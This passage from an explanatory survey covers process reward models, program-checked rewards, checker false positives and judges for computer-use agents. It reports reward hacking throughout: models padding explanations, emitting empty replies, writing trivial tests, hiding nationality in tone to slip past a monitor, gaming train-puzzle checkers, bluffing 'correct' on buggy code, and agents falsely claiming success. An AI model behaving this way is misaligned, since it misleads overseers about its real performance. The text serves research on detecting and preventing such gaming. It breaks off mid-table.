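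*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained reward models on both kinds of label. Human labels were best for locating errors, even with the least data, and sampled labels were worst. But when the task was to pick the best of eight solutions, sampled labels came first and human labels last. This fits how sampled labels are made, since both they and the test depend on the final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that sampling removes the human annotator but the labels still depend on the final answer. Sampled labels are therefore a more detailed check of the outcome, not an independent assessment of the reasoning.

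### Combining the step scores

Most uses of a process reward model need one number per solution. Here is how three rules for combining step scores would score a solution with ten fairly safe steps and a solution with three steps, one of them doubtful.

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | Steps at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 2.6 |

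Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which they treat as the probability that every step is correct. The product slightly penalises long solutions. The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step, and the sum favours longer solutions when the scores are positive. The product and the minimum work about equally well for choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

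The rule matters far more in training, because the policy can change the number and kind of steps it writes. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from the current step to the end. If the calendar agent received a reward of 0.1 every time it checked a colleague's availability, it could check the same colleague ten times and collect 1.0, and finishing the job would only stop it from collecting more.

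Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a version of this in maths when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a process reward model fitted to PRM800K. When they summed the step scores, the model learned to write high-scoring thinking steps about the problem and leave out the solution. Training collapsed at update 25. By update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

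They then switched to the minimum, giving each step up to the worst one the worst step's score and later steps no reward. Many high-scoring steps could no longer outweigh a bad one, and the model's average rose to 49.3%. At about update 270, however, the model started giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The reward model processes text from left to right, so its high scores for these openings couldn't take into account that nothing followed. This happened in every run that relied on process rewards alone.

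A third exploit came from the average that training subtracts from each score. When Cheng and colleagues computed this average per step, solutions with more steps lost more reward. The model learned to write each solution as one very long step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to check.

### Right answers and right reasons

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Some learned only from whether the final answer was right, and others learned to imitate full human solutions. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

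They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one false step.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model fitted to final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
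| Human solutions | Reward model fitted to final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model fitted to step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Reward model fitted to step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of feedback produced similarly accurate final answers, but training on final answers alone left much more incorrect reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model had to find how many he uses in two days. It correctly multiplied six by two, but its stated reason was that "there are 2 days in a day". The trace figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

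The reward model trained on final answers also reduced trace error. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where false steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating a user may raise the user's reported satisfaction.

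Lightman and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion in favour of process supervision. They had a GPT-4 model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, and used a reward model to choose one solution per problem. The process reward model chose correctly 78.2% of the time. A reward model fitted to final answers did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 newer exam questions in maths and science, the process model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

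The training data for these two reward models differed, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison at small scale. They used a large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. The models trained on step labels performed better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as Lightman and colleagues. In the controlled comparison, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which matches the earlier result. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so knowing where the error is gives much more information than knowing that the attempt is wrong. Uesato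 and colleagues had also found that process feedback led to better reasoning than outcome feedback did.

Neither paper tested what happens when a policy trains against step scores for thousands of updates. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train their generator against the scores. Uesato and colleagues trained their model for only five rounds, each time to imitate its own highest-scoring solutions.

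### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models early in the development of its R1 reasoning model and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a learned model to grade steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and retraining that model to keep up requires its own pipeline. DeepSeek trained reasoning without any neural reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports hacking of a learned reward model for helpfulness, whose scores could rise while performance on complex reasoning fell.

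A later survey by Liu and colleagues also finds that process reward models often beat outcome models at choosing among solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where reward hacking can be severe. Another survey, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), describes them as more prone to rewarding length than checks against the correct answer are. When a reward model chooses the best of 1,860 solutions, its mistakes can affect the choice only if an unmodified model happens to write a solution that triggers one, whereas training makes such solutions more common.

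Some developers keep step scores but tie them to checked answers. PRIME derives the scores from outcome labels and updates the reward model as the policy changes. Cheng and colleagues gave their model answer checks on 800 of 8,000 problems and process rewards on all of them, and training became about as stable as with answer checks alone. They report that the combination averaged 53.3% across benchmarks, against 49.3% for process rewards alone and 48.3% for answer checks alone. Nearly all of that lead comes from one competition test, where the combined model scored 82.5% and the others 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three models averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The gain in speed is more convincing. With process rewards, the model needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

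### Seven flawed judges and an exact one

In most of this research, nobody knows exactly how good each piece of reasoning was. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute this. A rule-based gate allows or blocks a software agent's actions, and a language model has to state the gate's decision and explain which features of the request led to it. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features just large enough to settle the decision whatever the others are.

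The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to a real reason, with recall, the share of a reason's features that the explanation cites. The combination, called F1, is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excess length and a wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites just those three scores 1. If it adds five irrelevant features, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 3/8 and the score to 0.55.

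Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged this judge in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 updates. The exact judge also scored the model, but its scores did not influence training. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The model's true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values for one setting, they come from two runs.

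| Judge | What is wrong with it | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Has no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.043, 0.143, 0.308 | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678 and 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
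| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Reads the cited features with another model | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The outcome-only judge stopped providing a useful training signal almost immediately. The model already stated nearly every decision correctly, so all its attempts at a request received 1, which made Ψ zero. This happened on 137 of the 150 updates, and true reward drifted slightly downward. Outcome checks can still improve a model's decisions while it gets some of them wrong, but in this experiment they provided no signal about the reasons behind those decisions.

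The sufficiency and recall-only judges did more active harm. On average they score explanations above their true worth, and neither penalizes padding. In the sufficiency runs, the model went from citing five or six features to about eight. In one run, the judge's average score on held-out requests reached 0.940 while the true reward was 0.667. Every statement in a padded explanation can accurately describe the request and still be irrelevant to the decision.

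Coarse and stale judges did little damage because they mostly ranked explanations correctly even when their scores were off. The language-model judge was also harmless, but its task was easy because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the program did the rest. The result therefore doesn't show that a language model can safely judge whether a reason is true.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted damage against the product of selection error and the share of updates that carried any signal. When that product was the same, optimistic judges did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A pessimistic judge wastes training by withholding credit from good work, but an optimistic judge trains the policy toward the wrong target. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's selection error before training, and leaning toward pessimism when some error is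 unavoidable.

The direction of these effects is better established than their size. On a second implementation, the sufficiency judge caused damage in all ten runs, but the damage ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the team couldn't explain the difference. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. When they tested the padding model on 14 real access policies, it still cited nearly everything, yet it had the highest F1 of any model tested. Even an exact score can fail to reveal a fault like this if it combines several measures, as F1 does.

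### Rewarding a step by approval

Scoring every step correctly still wouldn't remove all hacks, because reinforcement learning normally passes later rewards back to earlier steps. A policy can learn a harmless-looking step because it sets up an undeserved reward further on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting that link. Ordinary training chooses the action at step t to maximise all the rewards that follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, counts only the current step:

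$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+A_t$$

The approval A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its results. The policy can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance. Uesato and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022. When training on step scores, they already kept the best of 96 candidates for each step regardless of what came later.

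Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings designed to contain a multi-step hack. In the coding task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were valid and correct but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then a poor program that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward from the same judges, but its programs did better on held-out tests.

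In the loan task, a model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewriting, and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality detected almost nothing. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its results.

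The third setting was sensor gaming in a small grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the episode. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed one box in and stopped.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the outcome of letting a frozen model finish the job. The policy soon learned to influence the frozen model through its tone. The sampled step labels described earlier therefore can't be used as a source of approval.

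MONA's main drawback is that it gives up good strategies the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and an overseer would probably not have approved. They prove that if approval equals the value of carrying on as a given expert would, the trained policy does at least as well as that expert, so the method can exceed human performance. But it will generally earn less reward than unrestricted training, and they haven't measured the loss on realistic work. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and would rather look for hacks in those and fix them.

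The method also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. The coding model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected result, and a chatbot could still flatter a user in one reply. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

### When a false step looks sound

If the overseer can't judge a step, process supervision is just output grading on smaller outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Lightman and colleagues give an example of a wrong step that a process reward model accepted. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match afterwards. The model's solution counted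 five ways to exchange the same colour, one for each colour, out of 30 possibilities, giving a probability of 1/6. But when Bob chooses, he has two balls of the colour Alice sent, so ten of the 30 possibilities leave the bags matching and the answer is 1/3.

Grading one step at a time helps here because everything needed to check the step is in the problem and the lines above it, and a careful reader can recount the balls more easily than audit a long solution in one go. An agent's steps often can't be checked from the text alone. Whether "I checked all three calendars and everyone is free" is true depends on the calendars, so a judge needs to see the calendar software's own responses as well as the agent's account.

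Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. A problem can also be invisible in any single piece of work. In one loan application, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model trained in the ordinary way wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income and that the margin needed careful consideration. An overseer who read only the English version would have seen a sensible remark about a tight budget.

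## Checking answers by program, and what false positives teach

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so nobody has to judge whether the text sounds right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is outcome verification by such a program, called the checker or verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this method.

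An answer checker extracts the final answer from a reply and compares it with a known one. For code, a checker runs unit tests, which give the code inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every inference follows. For agents, a program can query the state they leave behind.

Flattery does not change the score that any of these programs gives. Suppose a user writes that she is fairly sure 17 × 24 is 418. A rater who shares her belief may prefer a reply that agrees with her, but the checker extracts 418 from that reply, compares it with 408 and gives 0, however warm or confident the reply is.

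A result can still pass without the task being done, because the program checks only part of what the developer wants. A right answer can follow from invalid reasoning. A function that should sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three expected outputs. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If a theorem is mistranslated so that its assumptions contradict each other, a valid proof of the formal version doesn't establish the original theorem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that lists 4,833 findings, including statements of this kind.

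### How often checkers are wrong

Checkers produce false negatives, where they reject a success, as well as false positives. Answer checkers mostly make false negatives, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5". In figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. Almost every maths answer they accept is right, with odd exceptions such as a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

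Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, by passing wrong code. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, an AI system writes a change to the code (a patch) and tests check whether it works. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled in one audit, an automated attacker found a patch that passed despite being known to be wrong. OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular change may also reject other valid solutions.

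Replacing the rules with a language model doesn't remove the errors. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

### A rare exploit

Nearly all such figures come from a fixed set of answers, but training changes which answers the policy gives. The example below uses illustrative numbers to show why this matters.

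A policy uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts at a set of problems. The exploit never solves the problem but passes the checker 60% of the time. The policy's other attempts are right 30% of the time, and the checker accepts 2% of the wrong ones.

A developer samples 10,000 attempts, 9,900 honest and 100 exploits, to measure the checker's false-positive rate. The checker accepts about 139 of the 6,930 honest attempts that are wrong, and 60 of the exploits. That makes about 199 false positives among 7,030 wrong answers, a rate of about 2.8%, which looks safe.

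An honest attempt scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.314 on average, and the exploit scores 0.6. The average over all attempts is about 0.317. Ψ, the score minus that average, is therefore about +0.28 for a typical exploit and slightly negative for a typical honest attempt, so training makes the exploit more common.

| Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are right | False-positive rate |
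|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.7% | 29.7% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 45.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 0% | 60.0% |

The checker is the same in every row, and the reward rises throughout. But training doesn't always lead to the exploit, because honest attempts also improve and earn more than the exploit once they are right more than about 59% of the time. The result depends on whether use of the exploit grows faster than the accuracy of honest attempts.

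### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Several studies conclude that training tolerates a faulty checker well. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the theory behind this view. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is a quantity known as Youden's J:

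$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If J is positive, correct answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training improves the policy and the checker's errors only slow it down. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing systematic, and if J is negative, it gets worse. In the example above, J starts at about 0.97, so the theory predicts almost normal learning. That prediction can fail because the theory treats the checker's errors as random, but the policy can learn to use an exploit.

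Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random verification errors on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to write short Python programs. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a group of attempts at a problem, and they drew the errors afresh each time the problem came up. With p at 20% or less, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached with correct results, though the confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. At 30%, the average was 2 points below the score with correct results, and from 40% it dropped substantially.

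The arithmetic explains why so much noise does so little harm. Reversing a whole group's results turns each Ψ into −Ψ, so the average becomes

$$(1-p)\Psi - p\Psi = (1-2p)\Psi$$

At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its strength. Errors that affected individual attempts or individual tests did more harm. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 90.0% to about 86%. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't model the persistent blind spots that real test suites have. For example, a suite with no test for an empty list will always accept an otherwise correct program that crashes on empty lists.

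In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of persistent error. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and gave the checker a deliberate flaw, such as accepting any reply that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its replies with it, kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, and stopped improving at 64.3% correct. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code, made up the output, and ended at 0.6% correct. A model trained with a correct checker reached 85.6%.

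Egashira and colleagues took the replies that contained a trigger word before training and measured whether they were better or worse than average by the true reward. A common trigger led to collapse if those replies were worse and to a plateau if they were better. Rare triggers that appeared in worse replies usually died out.

The false-positive rate at the start didn't predict any of this. In another version, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true one, and the model plateaued. The researchers then halved the range, accepting only answers on one side of the true value. This checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it taught the model to aim too high or too low.

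False negatives did far less damage, even when extreme. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese. Another added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

### Inherited errors and amplified ones

Egashira and colleagues planted their flaws. Studies of flaws that nobody planted disagree about whether training makes a model exploit them more.

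Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars and identifies which trains go east, and the model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, since only a real rule still works after the renaming.

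Over 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-nano gave 368 answers that passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The larger GPT-5 gave 4, and the models not trained with verifiable rewards gave none. GPT-5-mini gave more of these answers at higher reasoning effort, with none at low, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers disguised the list as a rule in which a train goes east if it has one named car, or another named car, and so on.

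Comparing finished models gives weak evidence about the cause, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards gave no such answers either. Helff and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice, once with the original checker and once with the renaming built into the reward. With the original checker, the model's reward and its score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, then diverged, reaching a gap of about 3.5 on a ten-point scale by step 500. With the renaming built in, the gap stayed near zero.

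In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found no such growth. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 simple Python problems under two reward schemes, with five runs of each. One scheme based the reward on the problems' original tests, about three per problem. The other used a later set of about 105 tests per problem, which catches many incorrect programs that the original tests miss.

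The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On 292 new problems, scored with the larger set of tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned reward from the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, unusual conventions or time limits.

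The share of reward that went to false positives didn't grow during training, even in runs of twice the length, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing errors and didn't teach new ones. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results, but they don't show what happens in longer runs or with larger models. Training also improved the models by only 2 or 3 points on new problems of the same kind under either set of tests, so a bad reward had little learning to disrupt.

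There is a theoretical reason to expect inheritance. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, with strength β, the best possible policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model and r is the reward. All accepted answers have the same r, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the starting model gave the correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong but accepted one 3% of the time, the ratio stays at ten to one.

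In practice, training makes small updates to parameters that all prompts share, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. The exploit in the earlier example spreads this way. The policy can't predict which attempts will pass, but it can learn to use the exploit on every prompt.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this effect in a setting small enough to compute exactly. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each. They varied only how many problems shared a wrong answer, so the false-positive rate stayed constant.

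Every problem that accepts a wrong answer pushes the network toward it, and every problem that rejects it pushes the network away. In the simplest case, the push from the other problems has the sign of

$$u - V$$

where u is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and V is the share of the network's answers that currently pass. If half its answers pass, training pushes up a wrong answer that 60% of problems accept and pushes down one that 40% accept. Once 70% of its answers pass, training pushes both down. In general, u has to be weighted by how likely the network is to give that wrong answer on each problem.

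Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on just one problem, training lowered the share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, and single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

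Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagree. Zhang's weak tests accept different mistakes on different problems, whereas a trick such as editing the test file works on every problem. Listing the trains by name seems to be a similar trick, since it works on any puzzle. This explanation is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the weighted u for a real language model. Zhang also found that false positives stayed level, although the theory predicts that rare ones decline.

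### Finding errors the reward can't show

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker. One stopped it from accepting a wrong answer that it had accepted on every problem, and the other stopped it from accepting the same number of scattered wrong answers. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second, and 38 points higher at the higher learning rate. With both repairs, the checker's reward ended at 97% or more, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the difference in accuracy.

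Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this problem is general. They use a smooth, continuous version of training (gradient flow) with a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) of all answers are correct. Correctness falls while reward rises when

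$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass. Suppose p, the share of answers accepted, rises from 50% to 60%, while q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 30% to 50%. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 35% to 30%, even though the reward curve rises. The shift can also reinforce itself, because part of the push toward accepted errors grows in proportion to q.

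Even a training record that contains every prompt, answer, score and update can't show whether the checker accepts wrong answers. Training depends only on the scores, so the same scores produce the same record whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. A monitor that has only the record will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases. A reviewer who knows the subject can do better, but only by using information that the checker didn't supply.

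Moya and colleagues get that information from audits, which label some accepted answers as right or wrong. They compute the change to the policy that makes the audited errors less likely, then remove any part of it that would affect how fast the pass rate grows. Every passing answer is either correct or an accepted error, so if this correction reduces accepted errors without changing the total, it increases correct answers by the same amount. The formal guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the errors the policy makes and the correction is strong enough to overcome the pull of the reward.

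The researchers tested this on a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace digits in a sequence. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The experiment shows that partial auditing can be enough, but it is weak evidence of how often such a collapse occurs in practice, because the researchers designed the hint to be tempting and showed the model examples of copying it.

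Researchers can run some checks for false positives before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which problems would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many generated answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. One flaw it discusses is treating a program's printed output as proof of correctness.

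Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker on one training step in ten mostly fixed the plateaus. Preventing collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the policy usually learned to do the arithmetic while still including the trigger word.

### Paying for an answer that no test can confirm

Sometimes a program can confirm one verdict but not the opposite one. Suppose a model must say whether a piece of code is buggy. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the code fails, a test can confirm this. If it answers "correct", passing tests don't rule out a bug. Training that rewards "correct" whenever the tests find no bug will also reward it when they miss one.

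Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked when training teaches a model to bluff, that is, to answer "correct" about buggy code. Let b be the payment for the unchecked verdict, r the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the probability that the model's counterexample works. On buggy code, a bluff earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

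$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

If a model's counterexamples work 70% of the time and each success earns a reward of 1, the model should start bluffing if the reward for answering "correct" is more than 0.7.

They tested this on bug-finding, on logic problems with the same structure, and on maths questions where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. Slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve in time. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic problems, four runs became much less honest at first and then recovered, ending with the honest verdict on 68–85% of relevant cases. They compared these with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate. Its average reward was the same at the start, but it didn't reward improvement, and all four lottery runs ended in bluffing.

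Setting the reward for honest verdicts too high also fails. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a high reward, which gives the model time to get better at finding counterexamples, and then lowering it. On the harder logic problems, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to 4–15%, and none was more than 47% honest at the end. To use this result to set rewards, a developer has to know how often the model's evidence is valid, and that changes during training.

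### Passing the tests and getting merged

A program can pass its tests and still be unwelcome in a real project. The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change, or pull request, before merging it into the main code. They care whether the change fixes the problem, whether it breaks something else, and whether others can read it.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without being told who had written them. To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR counted an AI success rate of 34% as 50% of the human baseline.

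After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The share of tasks solved was on average 24 percentage points lower by their judgment than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejections were about style or project conventions, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. In a small check for the opposite error, the tests had rejected a valid solution on only 1 of 27 tasks.

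The comparison covers agents up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. They had one attempt each and couldn't revise their work after a review, as human developers normally can, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The comparison replaced a smaller one of 18 harder tasks, reviewed by METR's own staff. A training reward based on these tests would give full marks to many changes that a maintainer would send back, so the policy would have no incentive to fix what the maintainer objects to.

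Newer benchmarks are designed to include the maintainer's standards in the score. For FrontierCode, the coding company Cognition asked more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks from their own projects and define what they would merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that they spent over 40 hours on each task and that the false-positive rate is 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers, and covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and project conventions.

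Rewarding a score like this in training would narrow the gap between passing and being useful. However, someone or something has to apply the rubric to each attempt, and if a language model does it, the policy can again earn reward by persuading that model.

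## Judging an agent by the state it leaves behind

An agent that books meetings, edits documents or places orders changes databases, files and settings, and a judge can check the work by inspecting them. Many judges instead look at something more convenient, such as the agent's final message or the last screenshot.

### Why the last screen is weak evidence

An agent's closing message is only a claim about its work. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that was asked to record one video but recorded three clips and reported success. A judge that looked at the final screenshot and a script that a language model had written for the task both accepted the run, although the phone's media store showed the extra clips.

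Screenshots don't depend on the agent's honesty, but as *StateAct* points out, many different states of a program can produce the same image. A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number. If the user asked for a formula, only the formula is a success. A better vision model can't help, because the difference isn't in the image. Hidden rows and unsaved edits cause the same problem.

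### Reading the whole run

Earlier screenshots help if the deciding evidence appeared on screen at some point. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark receives up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer in one prompt. Another judge, WebJudge, reads the full list of actions but keeps only the few screenshots it rates most relevant. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, from Microsoft, argues that a long series of images makes the evidence hard to find and that a short selection may miss it.

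Microsoft's judge, the Universal Verifier, first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because a single model call that both wrote and scored the criteria tended to tailor them to what the agent had done. The verifier then rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. It scores the criteria twice, once from the agent's actions and text and once with the screenshots, and a mismatch suggests that the agent made something up. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

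The Microsoft team compared the judges with human labels on two sets of runs.

| Judge | In-house labels: failures accepted | In-house labels: successes rejected | Outside labels: failures accepted | Outside labels: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
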